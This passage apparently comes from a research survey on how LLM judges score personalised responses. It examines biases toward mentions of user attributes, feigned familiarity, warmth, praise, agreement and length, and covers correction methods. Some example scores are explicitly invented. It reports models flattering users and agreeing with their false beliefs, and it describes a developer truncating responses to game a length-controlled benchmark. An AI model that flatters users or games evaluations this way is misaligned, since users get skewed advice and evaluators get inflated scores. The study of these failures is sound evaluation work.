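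The gaps may also reflect which model wrote each response. Claude mentioned attributes in only 5% of its own responses, so the responses without mentions include nearly all of Claude's. If Claude as a judge scored its own responses higher (family preference), its gap would be negative even if mentions had no effect on its scores. The human gap could be affected in the same way, since the annotators gave their highest ratings to responses by GPT-5.4 and Claude.

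Zhang and colleagues also compared how often each model mentions attributes when it writes with how strongly it rewards mentions when it judges. The Spearman correlation was 0.90, which suggests that a model's writing habits are reflected in its scoring. But the comparison included only five models, so this correlation means that the two rankings match except for one swap between neighbours. Of the 120 possible orderings, 10 would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so the exact two-sided probability is about 8%, whereas the paper reports 4%. Family preference could also produce this correlation, because a model that often mentions attributes has written many of the responses in the group with mentions.

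Three outsiders hired through Prolific, an online recruitment service, gave all the human ratings. Someone whose own job is mentioned in an answer may find the mention considerate or creepy when an onlooker would not. The same researchers' blog post, the Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), cautions that averaging annotators' ratings into one human standard removes the individual differences that personalisation is meant to serve.

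### Users rating answers to their own questions

First-person ratings support the same conclusion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, along with personal details and recent events. One of three models then answered each question twice, once with nine of that person's stored details and once with none. The participants chose the answer they would rather receive. Both answers came from the same model, so differences between models can't explain the result.

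On the 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference, they chose the personalised answer 45.0% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge that saw the participants' personal details chose it in 67.2% of pairs, and Skywork, a reward model, chose it in 81.1%. Skywork's preference reversed when the researchers withheld those details, so the personal information in the prompt caused its preference for personalised answers. GPT-5.2 predicted the participant's choice 58.1% of the time, against 55.0% for a rule that always picks the non-personalised answer.

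The researchers also varied how strongly they pushed the writing model to use what it knew. These percentages cover all the comparisons, including ties.

| Instruction to the writing model | Users preferred the personalised answer | Users preferred the generic answer | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use details only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use details where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
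| Use details whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

A judge that rewards visible use of the persona would probably rank these instructions in the opposite order. The study did not isolate the effect of mentions, though, because the two answers could also differ in their advice, length and layout. The researchers also used a model to select the pairs with the largest differences based on personal details, so light personalisation is under-represented. The participants were not perfectly consistent either. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, strong preferences pointed the same way 73.9% of the time.

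### Adding or deleting only the mention

An experiment can isolate the effect of mentioning a user's attributes by changing only the mention and keeping everything else fixed. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses this design to study other biases. It attaches irrelevant labels to responses, such as the author's age or ethnicity, and measures how the judge's verdict shifts. It also checks whether a judge that changes its verdict cites the label as the reason. An evaluator can apply the same check to a persona judge's written explanation. If the explanation praises "tailored advice" when the advice is identical, the judge is treating the mention itself as tailoring.

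Responses A and B from the sleep example form a test pair, since B only adds the words "As a nurse and a runner" to A's advice. Two more versions help to interpret the difference in their scores. One starts with a phrase of similar length that refers to nobody in particular, and the other names attributes the user doesn't have. The scores here are invented.

| Version | Opening added to the same advice | Judge's score |
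|---|---|---|
| A | none | 6.0 |
| Neutral opening | "As a rule for most adults" | 6.2 |
| False mention | "As a teacher and a swimmer" | 5.5 |
| B | "As a nurse and a runner" | 8.0 |

B scores 2.0 points higher than A. The neutral opening adds 0.2 points, perhaps because it is longer or reads more smoothly, so the mention itself accounts for the other 1.8. The false mention lowers the score, so this judge matches words against the persona and does not reward every personal form of address.

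A further check is to score the same versions without the persona. If B still beats the neutral opening, the judge rewards responses that sound personal, whether or not the details are right. Spohn and colleagues warn that a style the judge generally favours can raise a system's scores even without personalisation.

An evaluator can also run the test in reverse, by deleting mentions of the user's attributes from the responses they want to score. Response D, the useful daytime plan, scored 7 in the original example, so B beat it 8 to 7. Deleting B's six-word opening turns it back into A, so D now wins 7 to 6 and the ranking of the two systems reverses.

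Adding empty mentions of the user's attributes to responses shows how much they raise the judge's scores, while deleting them from a particular system's responses shows how much of its score depends on them. For example, if a system's measured personalisation gain is 1.2 points and falls to 0.3 when its responses are rescored without the empty mentions, those mentions account for three quarters of the gain.

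#### What to delete

Some mentions are useful to the user. In "Because you work nights, sleep as soon as you get home", the first clause gives the reason for the advice and lets her object if she has since moved to the day shift. The editor should therefore remove a mention only if the advice and the reasons for it stay the same, and someone should check a sample of the edits.

The user ratings in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* support this distinction. Its researchers modelled which answer participants would choose. The personalised answer was more likely to win when the stored details justified its personal assumptions (standardised weight +0.32), and less likely when it assumed more about the user than the question established (−0.20). These weights describe associations, but they give no reason to treat every personal reference as a fault.

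Even an empty mention may be worth something to some users. The judge's bias is therefore the part of its reaction that users don't share:

excess reward = judge's mention effect − users' mention effect

Each effect is the average score with the mention minus the average score with the neutral opening. If the effect is 1.8 for the judge and 0.1 for users rating the same versions, the excess is 1.7. Without user ratings, the test still measures how strongly the judge reacts to the mention, but the evaluator has to assume how strongly it should react.

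#### Running it on a sample

One question gives little evidence, because scores vary between runs. With 200 questions and a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the paired differences, the average effect has a margin of error of about ±0.2. The sample should include several kinds of attribute, because a judge might reward a mention of someone's hobby but not of their age.

Single grades suit this test well because the judge sees each version on its own. If the judge compares A with B directly, the mention is the only difference between them, so even a slight preference could decide every verdict. It is better to compare A and B separately with the same third response, in both orders, and measure how much B's win rate exceeds A's. This is closer to a real evaluation, where the responses also differ in content.

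### Judges told to look for misuse

Judges may reward mentions of the user's attributes because they haven't been instructed not to, and evidence from Feng and colleagues supports this explanation. Their GPT-4.1 judge scored five kinds of error from 0 to 5, rather than rating how personalised a response was. The errors included confining the answer to a preference when general suggestions would also help, and padding it with needless restatements of what the user likes. B's opening might count as the latter. Two annotators scored responses with the same guidelines, and their agreement with the judge was 0.87 on quadratic-weighted kappa. This version of Cohen's kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference.

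This very good agreement shows that a judge can apply a clear definition of misuse much as people do. But the judge had help that an ordinary evaluation lacks, because the benchmark specified for each question whether the preference should be ignored, used in support or allowed to dominate the answer. In a separate test, models had to choose among these three treatments themselves, and even the model that had served as the judge did poorly. GPT-4.1 recognised only 28% of the preferences that it should have ignored and GPT-5 only 12%, compared with 86% for people.

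The annotators also worked from the judge's own guidelines. A kappa of 0.87 means that both applied those guidelines consistently, but users might disagree with the guidelines. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar success on a weaker test. Six annotators reviewed 102 records and accepted its judge's assessment of irrelevant personalisation 89.71% of the time. They could see the judge's score and reasoning when they decided, and accepting a plausible explanation is easier than reaching the same score independently.

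*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closer to the situation of an ordinary evaluator. It gave the judge criteria that covered using relevant personal details, leaving them out where appropriate, and avoiding unsupported assumptions, but did not tell it which details applied. The judge had to predict which answer the user chose. With the criteria, its accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.6%, or about four more correct pairs out of 291. The judge may have become better at spotting misused details without becoming much more accurate, because users were choosing the better answer overall. A statistical model that learned from other users how much weight to give each criterion reached 72.8%, so the criteria were informative but the judge combined them badly.

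A judge that looks for misuse of the user's attributes can also favour generic responses too much. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for three kinds of over-personalisation: irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement with the user, and repetition. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without a memory of the user and between 38 and 78 with one. The near-perfect score is partly automatic, because a model without a memory of the user has no personal details to mention. If this were the only test, the generic response would always win, so *OP-Bench* also tests whether the model can recall what the user said. The fixes that most reduced over-personalisation, by up to 20%, often made recall worse, by up to 8.5%.

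Hu and colleagues' repetition test measures how similar a model's answers are to each other, which the add-or-delete test misses. A single reference to marathon running may do no harm, but the same reference in twenty consecutive answers would annoy most people, and a judge that sees one response at a time can't notice the repetition. Hu and colleagues ask a series of related questions, represent the meaning of each answer numerically, and subtract the average similarity between answers from 1. A low score means that the answers are nearly the same. Because related questions should get somewhat similar answers anyway, the useful comparison is with the same model's score when it answers without the persona.

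A judge with instructions about misuse also needs the add-or-delete test. It can reasonably score B slightly below A for the pointless opening if users do the same. It should not lower the score for "because you work nights" when that clause explains the advice. If it lowers the score in both cases, the new instructions have replaced a reward for mentions with a penalty for them.

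## Testing whether the judge rewards warmth, flattery and apparent familiarity

Deleting mentions of the persona's attributes doesn't change response C, because it contains none. Its warm opening implies that the model knows the nurse, but it states no fact that a judge could check against the persona.

### Writing as if the model knew the user

Spohn and colleagues had a model write as if it knew users it had no information about. In the same experiment, they also tested a warm style and a judge with a full persona. The prompts came from UltraChat, a public dataset of chat conversations. Qwen3.5-27B answered each prompt three times, once with no special instruction, once as if it knew the user well, and once in a warm style. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B answered each prompt with no special instruction.

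The judge rated every response for overall quality and then for personalisation under three conditions: with no persona, with a random profile of style traits such as "enthusiastic" or "anxious", and with a random persona from a collection of synthetic Americans.

| Response | Quality | Fit, no persona | Fit, trait profile | Fit, full persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
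| 27B, as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| 27B, warm style | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| 0.8B, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

Without a persona, the judge could only assess whether a response sounded personal, so the question it was given partly explains the 8.89. Giving it a full persona cut the effect of feigned familiarity from 6.99 points to 0.97. The effect should have been zero or negative, because these responses contained no information about the user and were worse in general.

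Some of the effect probably remains because a persona helps the judge catch false details but not vague ones. A judge can see that "as a teacher" is wrong for a nurse, but "I know how rough these stretches get for you" fits almost any persona. Spohn and colleagues don't analyse which phrases raised the scores, so this explanation is a guess.

Higher scores for warmth are less clearly a bias, because some users want it. But the users were drawn at random, and the warm style still raised the average fit score under all three conditions. With the trait profile, it raised the score slightly more than feigned familiarity did.

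The scores with a full persona are very low. Two of the averages are below 1, although the stated scale runs from 1 to 10, and the paper doesn't explain this. Such low scores make percentages misleading. Feigned familiarity raised the score by 120% and warmth raised it by 36%, but those are increases of 0.97 and 0.29 points, and the judge still correctly rated every response as a poor fit.

Whether 0.97 points matters depends on how much real personalisation would add, which this test didn't measure because none of the four responses was really personalised. The gain from feigned familiarity would be about a sixth as large as the gain from a good system that raised the score from 0.8 to 7, but more than half as large if that system reached only 2.5.

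### How general quality leaks into the fit score

The small model scored 16–30% lower than the large one on fit, depending on what information the judge was given about the user, although neither model had any user information to personalise its responses with.

A judge asked how well a response suits someone should probably mark down a confused answer, because it suits nobody. But an evaluator can mistake the resulting difference in scores for evidence of personalisation. For example, if a team compares personalised responses from its new model with generic responses from its old one, the measured gain will include any general improvement in the model.

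Leakage from quality into fit scores can also hide part of a style bias. With the trait profile, the large model beat the small one by 3.08 points on quality and 1.46 on fit, or about 0.47 points of fit per point of quality. Feigned familiarity lowered quality by 1.60 points, and at that rate the drop should have lowered fit by about 0.76 points. Fit rose by 0.61 instead, so the familiar style may have added about 1.4 points. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two models differed only in quality and that fit rises linearly with quality.

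The simplest precaution is to have the same model write the personalised and the generic response, but this isn't enough. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, points out that a procedure can still change a model's style in ways that a judge favours. The evaluator should also have a judge score both responses for quality without the persona. If fit rises while quality falls, as they did here, someone should read a sample of the responses before anyone reports a gain. Spohn and colleagues' remedy is to randomise which styles the simulated users prefer, which brought all four sets of responses to within about 2% of the same score.

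### Warm tone, praise and agreement

"Flattery" and "sycophancy" can each refer to several behaviours, and a judge may reward one without rewarding the others.

- Warm tone expresses sympathy or friendliness, as in "I understand why you feel that way".
- Praise makes a positive judgement about the user or their work, as in "That is a brilliant insight".
- Agreement adopts the user's opinion or factual claim.

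The first two examples come from *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), which treats emotional validation and praise as separate behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates praise from agreement. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model repeats a false claim after giving the right answer to a neutral prompt. A response can praise and disagree at once: "That's a thoughtful question, but a glass of wine will make your sleep worse."

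Kelley and Riedl show that personalisation changes tone and agreement separately. They gave nine models random user personas with no instructions for using them. GPT-4o-mini then compared the resulting answers with generic answers, where a score of 50% means no difference.

| Setting | What the judge compared | Personalised answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disputes in which the user was at fault | emotional validation | 63.8% |
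| Moral disputes in which the user was at fault | acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Personal advice | emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Debate | openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

In personal advice, the personalised answers were warmer but challenged the user's view of the problem more often. In debate, they conceded more to the user. An evaluator who measured only warmth would have missed both changes.

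The results also show why a judge's bias toward warmth distorts the personalisation gain. Personalised answers are usually warmer than generic ones, even when the model isn't asked for warmth.

Kelley and Riedl's figures on framing are probably less reliable than those on validation. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, found that a Gemini 3 Flash judge agreed well with people about emotional validation but was unreliable about whether a response accepted the user's framing. Kelley and Riedl used GPT-4o-mini, so the problem may not apply equally to their judge. They add that users themselves may not separate validation from acceptance of their framing, since they may take a very sympathetic answer as agreement.

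#### When praise is excessive

Praise is hard for a persona judge because the right amount depends on the persona. "Well done for running five kilometres!" may encourage a beginner, but it would sound odd to the nurse, who runs marathons. Vennemeyer and colleagues put this into a formula:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The warranted amount of praise rises with the quality of what the user said and falls with the ability expected of that user. A model measures the praise given by labeling each sentence as praise of the person, their effort or the result, and rating its strength. The formula never penalizes a response for praising too little.

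The measure reached an AUROC of 0.919 against human labels. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen response with excessive praise above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.4, used as a generic judge, reached only 0.700. This suggests that a strong judge model doesn't reliably notice excessive praise. However, the comparison favours the measure, because Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted its parameters to labels by two authors and tested it on other labels by the same two. Two experienced teachers from outside the team agreed with those authors only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.454.

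Excessive praise was also far more common on some topics than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning but only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. A test made up of factual questions would therefore contain little flattery and could miss even a strong bias toward it in the judge.

### Agreement with the user's opinions

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* contains the most relevant test of agreement in personalised responses. Its benchmark, PRISK, has two parts on sycophancy. One uses disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the asker to be in the wrong, and a response fails if it doesn't indicate this. The other gives a model a persona with a strong opinion and asks a neutral question on the same topic. In one example, the persona is a committed pragmatist who finds German Idealism deliberately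 obscure, and the question is how to evaluate Hegel's place in the history of philosophy.

For the opinion questions, the judge, GPT-5.1, compares the personalised response with a generic one and scores how far it has drifted towards the user's view. A score of 5 means the response is as balanced as the generic one, and 1 means it is heavily skewed or explicitly mentions the preference. The paper converts this to a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more drift.

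Adding a user profile lowered all 13 models' scores, 11 of them by more than half. GPT-5.4 fell from 76.2 to 10.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 49.0 to 1.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55.1 to 0.9. GPT-5.4-mini was least affected, falling from 99.5 to 64.6.

A model with no profile cannot follow an opinion it has never seen, so its starting score should be close to 100. Nine models scored above 99, but four scored between 49 and 77. The paper doesn't make clear whether the judge found drift that wasn't there or these totals include the Reddit disputes, where a model can side with the user without a profile.

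A second experiment avoids the problem by reversing the opinion in the persona. When the user favoured B over A instead of A over B, 94.8% of responses moved to the opposite side. Nothing else about the user changed, so this is strong evidence that the stated opinion caused the skew.

The scoring rule also does not separate agreeing with the user from mentioning the user's attributes. A response to the pragmatist that begins "You favour pragmatism, so here is the best case for Hegel" can get the lowest score because it mentions the preference, even though it argues against the user's view. An evaluator who borrows this rule should score mention and skew separately.

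In the paper's human check, annotators accepted an average of 84.8% of the judge's verdicts on sycophancy, with a range of 76.5% to 91.2%. As with irrelevant personalisation, they saw the judge's answer first. The check covered only 34 sycophancy records, so the margin of error is also around 12 percentage points.

#### Fitting a preference without serving the user

A persona judge might give the skewed answer about Hegel a high score for fit, because it matches the persona's opinion and the user might well enjoy it. But the answer argues for what the user already believed, when the user had asked for an evaluation of Hegel.

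The problem arises because a persona often lists tastes and opinions together. "Prefers short answers" describes how the nurse wants to receive advice. If her persona also said "believes that a glass of wine helps her sleep", that would be a false claim about the world, because alcohol tends to disrupt sleep later in the night. A response that recommends the wine fits her persona but makes her problem worse. The model can't ignore all her opinions, though. If she asked for a novel, it would need to take her low opinion of crime fiction into account.

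A stated preference can also conflict with the user's own goal. Kelley and Riedl built a set of 250 such conflicts, for example between a taste for extreme workouts and a wish to avoid injury. Over ten rounds of pushback, the model they tested increasingly gave in to the immediate preference. It gave in more often when the pushback drew on personal experience, but giving it the user's persona alone did not have this effect.

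Whether a judge is wrong to reward agreement therefore depends on what its score is meant to measure. Many judge prompts ask which response the user would prefer, and a judge that predicts the user will prefer agreement may be right. In the PRISK study, when models received a profile, the drift score fell from 86.9 to 30.9, but annotators' average usefulness rating rose slightly, from 3.9 to 4.1 out of 5. The annotators evidently didn't find the skewed responses less useful. A team that wants its score to mean "this helped the user" needs to check accuracy and balance separately, because preference judges and usefulness ratings may not reveal the skew.

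### Judges' taste for flattering and vague text

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) measured what judges reward, whereas the studies above mostly measure how models write. It tested five features, including sycophancy and vagueness, using pairs of responses meant to differ in only one of them.

Each sycophantic pair started with a question that expresses an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered the question, then rewrote its answer to be more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. It then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable language. Judges compared the two rewrites and never saw the original answer. Rewriting can change a text in other ways, such as making it smoother, so if only one response had been rewritten, a judge might have preferred it for that reason.

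Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the version with the added feature. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from the majority choice of three people.

The three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. GPT-4o had been instructed not to be over the top when rewriting the responses, so fairly mild flattery was enough to sway the judges. But the instruction covered both tone and agreement, and the judges may have been rewarding only one of them. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, and they saw no persona.

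The human figure of 50% could mean that each person saw little difference between the two versions, or that some liked the flattery and others disliked it. On the 85 pairs with a clear majority, the paper reports 74.1% agreement, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure, so the raters had almost no shared opinion about which version was better. If their tastes did differ, a persona that recorded the user's taste would help a judge, but an average over raters would hide the benefit.

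Miscalibration is therefore weak evidence of bias on these pairs, since even an excellent judge of individual taste could not predict a near-random majority. The skew is better evidence, because the LLM judges chose flattery much more often than people did, regardless of what the individuals wanted.

Vagueness matters for persona fit because a vague response is hard to fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite answers to research questions so that they touched on many aspects with little detail, and then to write a specific version of roughly the same length. Reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. The LLM judges also favoured vague answers more than people did. The human raters were the paper's own authors, who knew the subject but also knew what the study was about. Their agreement was 85.7%, well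 above chance.

#### Training judges to ignore flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the bias out of the reward models. They took existing training pairs in which neither response showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the response that people had rejected. They kept the original preference labels, so the reward models trained on many pairs in which the flattering or vague response was the rejected one.

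This worked for vagueness but not for sycophancy. For vagueness, skew fell by 29.8 percentage points and miscalibration fell by 22.7 (95% interval 9.4 to 36.0). For sycophancy, skew fell by 7.9 points and miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, but the intervals for both changes include zero.

Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the reward models already chose sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did, so the training overcorrected them. The LLM judges had the large bias, but they were proprietary models and did not receive the training, so this experiment cannot show whether the method would help them. A more general problem for persona judges is that the method teaches a model to always reject flattery, while some personas describe users who like a little of it.

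*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to 12 biases, including sycophancy and emotional tone, and trains both LLM judges and reward models. It reports that the training reduced bias while largely preserving the judges' general ability. Its benchmark usefully counts a changed verdict as bias only if the judge was right before the researchers added the flattery. Otherwise, a judge's inability to identify the right answer would be mistaken for bias. The paper's definition of sycophancy covers both agreeing with the user and flattering them, so an evaluator would need to separate the two before using the result.

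### Testing the judge with responses A and C

The test puts one of four openings before A's advice, which never changes. Each opening has 16 words, so length can't explain the differences in scores.

- Neutral: "Many people go through stretches of poor sleep, and the steps below often help with it."
- Warm: "Sleepless stretches are so rough on anyone, and a proper rest afterwards feels like a gift."
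- Familiar, from C: "I know how rough these sleepless stretches get for you, and you deserve a proper rest."
- Praise: "Asking about your sleep is a very wise decision, and it shows how sensible you are."

Some users want warmth, so a test should not count it as bias when a judge scores warm responses higher for them. The evaluator should therefore write the user's preferred tone into the persona and compare openings only while that preference stays the same. Three versions of the nurse's persona are enough: one with no mention of tone, one in which she likes warmth, and one in which she likes plain, businesslike answers. The scores below are invented.

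| Opening | No tone stated | Likes warmth | Likes plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Warm | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Familiar | 7.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Praise | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

This judge scores warmth sensibly. Compared with the neutral opening, the warm one scores 1.4 points higher when the nurse likes warmth and 0.5 lower when she likes plain answers. But the familiar opening scores 0.9 points above the warm one in every column, so the judge is rewarding the claim to know her regardless of the tone she prefers. Praise also scores higher than the neutral opening, even for the persona that asked for plain answers. Both results are hard to justify.

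Under the original persona, which says nothing about tone, the familiar opening raises the score of A's useless advice to 7.7, above the 7 the judge gave D, the sleep plan she could follow. Only users can settle whether the warm opening deserves its extra 0.6 points in this column. The evaluator can have users rate the same versions and subtract the change in their ratings from the change in the judge's, as with attribute mentions.

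A claim of familiarity such as "I know how rough these stretches get for you" is justified if the persona includes earlier conversations in which the nurse described her insomnia. Adding such a persona to the test shows whether the judge takes that history into account. The judge should give the familiar opening more credit when the history supports it than when it doesn't.

Warmth usually runs through the whole of a real response, so deleting the first sentence doesn't remove it. The evaluator can instead adapt the double rewrite. A model rewrites the system's response in a plain tone, then rewrites that plain version in a warm tone, and the judge scores both rewrites. Someone should check a sample of these pairs to confirm that both versions give the same advice. The sample should include many personal and moral questions, where models flatter most.

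Agreement needs its own test, because changing an opinion changes the content of a response. This test keeps the responses fixed and changes the persona. Suppose one response tells the nurse that wine will help her sleep and another says, in the same tone, that it won't. The judge compares them twice, once with a persona that includes her belief that wine helps and once without it. If the accurate response wins 90% of comparisons without the belief and 60% with it, the 30-point drop comes from the judge favoring the response that agrees with the user. On a matter of taste, such as which novel to read, the evaluator would want a similar shift, so questions of fact and questions of taste need separate results.

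## Controlling for length when users differ in how much they want to read

Each opening in the tone test had 16 words, so length could not affect the comparison. Real responses are rarely equal in length. In the sleep example, the generic response A has 53 words, the warm response C has 69, and D, the only plan the nurse can follow, has 25. A judge that gave longer responses higher scores would rank D last.

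Personalised answers are often longer than generic ones, probably because a model keeps the general advice and adds to it, such as by mentioning the user's job, expressing sympathy or explaining why a tip suits them. A persona can also make answers shorter. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied assistants that had stored a user's preference for short answers, and the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers fell from 478 words to 84. In both cases the personalised response differs from the generic one in length as well as content, and the judge's verdict doesn't separate the effects of the two.

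### Why longer answers win

Longer answers usually contain more information, which both people and LLM judges like. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality a judge perceives into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. They measure it as conditional entropy, and it grows with the word count.

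They tested this by having GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Answers repeated three times were longer but no more informative, and they lost more often than they won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. But detailed versions beat the originals, and the originals beat concise versions. This judge therefore favored answers that told the reader more, though the benefit had a limit. Answers averaging 708 words won 71% of comparisons with the standard ones, while answers averaging 913 words won 67%.

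LLM judges may have learned their preference for longer responses from human choices. In 14 public preference datasets, Hu and colleagues found that the responses people chose were generally longer than those they rejected. As with attribute mentions, the preference is a bias only to the extent that users don't share it. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, measured the preference for longer responses at 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for human judges, so people shared most of the LLM judges' apparent bias.

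Evaluators also can't assume that a current judge prefers longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges favoured answers expanded with filler, by 0.24 to 0.44 on its measure, while Claude leaned towards the shorter answer (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges usually chose the longer one. *Reliability without Validity* measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, but warns against extending this result to other rubrics or tasks.

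Claude's lean towards shorter answers suggests that a judge can also penalize padding. A common test would miss this because it pads the worse of two answers, and a judge that penalizes padding would still pick the better one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore also padded the better answer and checked whether judges switched to the worse one. Such a switch may not be a mistake, though. The original answers were equally correct and complete, and the better one was only clearer, so padding could have removed its advantage.

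### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The usual correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each system's responses with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues asked what a system's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

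P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(*d* / *s*) + ψ · γ), where logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

- θ is the system term. It captures how much the judge prefers the system to the baseline after the other terms have taken their share.
- *d* is the length of the system's response minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra word matters less than the one before. φ sets how strongly length affects the verdict.
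- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects this system's chances.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions. A system compared with itself still scores 50%. They estimate γ from all the systems on the leaderboard together. An evaluator with only a personalised and a generic system can't do this, so the example below leaves out the γ term.

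Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 1.0, and the personalised responses are typically one standard deviation longer than the generic ones. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the sum is 0.96 and the raw win rate is logistic(0.96), or 72%. Without the length term it is logistic(0.2), or 55%. The system still beats the baseline, but most of its apparent lead came from length.

The regression can separate the effect of length from other effects only if the length difference varies across comparisons. If every personalised response were about 50 words longer than its generic counterpart, we could not tell from the data whether the judge preferred it for its personalisation or its length. Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small, so when either term could explain an effect, the regression attributes it to the system term first. In a persona evaluation, this would attribute wins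 to personalisation that may have been due to length.

The penalty is meant to stop a form of cheating. A developer can cut every response to a few characters except those that are clearly better than the baseline's and about the same length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. A GPT-4 system altered this way scored 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Adding the penalty lowered the score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw figure.

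#### What the correction achieved

Asking a model for shorter or longer answers changed its raw AlpacaEval score a lot. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. Controlling for length narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. Across the tested models, the relative spread in scores between the concise, standard and verbose prompts fell from 25% to 10%.

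The ranking of systems also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although chance could still explain the improvement (p = 0.07). Two simpler corrections did slightly worse. Averaging the win rates for longer and shorter responses gave a correlation of 0.95, and dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference gave 0.96.

A match with the average ranking is weak evidence of any one user's preferences. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Arena users. On average, these personal rankings correlated with the overall one at 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates strengths from pairwise results. Much of the disagreement may be noise, because an average of 59 queries per user is very little data for ranking up to 20 models.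 Still, the 0.98 does not show that length control would reproduce the preferences of someone like the nurse.

### Style control and later extensions

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) applies the same idea to human votes in Chatbot Arena. It adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model, so that a vote depends on the strengths of the two models and on differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. It divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so an extra 20 tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

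Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Adjusting for these features changed the rankings considerably, with Grok-2-mini falling from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rising from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational, so if a response is longer because its reasoning is more careful, the adjustment would remove credit for that reasoning.

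Style control also differs from length-controlled AlpacaEval in that Arena votes come from the people who asked the questions, so the length coefficient partly measures their own preference for length. Subtracting it shows how the models would compare at equal length, which is reasonable for a leaderboard but may not be what a product team wants to know.

Later versions added more terms. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* includes emoji counts and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the May 2026 model also corrects for an advantage to the response on the left and to models from the same organisation as those in earlier turns of the conversation. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently there than in chat. A single style correction may likewise not fit all users.

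For judges that score each response separately, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the length bias as the average score of responses of similar length and subtracts it from the response's score. This improved the benchmark results of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points.

### When brevity is part of the fit

All these corrections aim to remove the effect of length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents one of them, acknowledges that human preference may depend on length, because some people explicitly ask for more detail. The same applies to users like the nurse, who explicitly asks for less.

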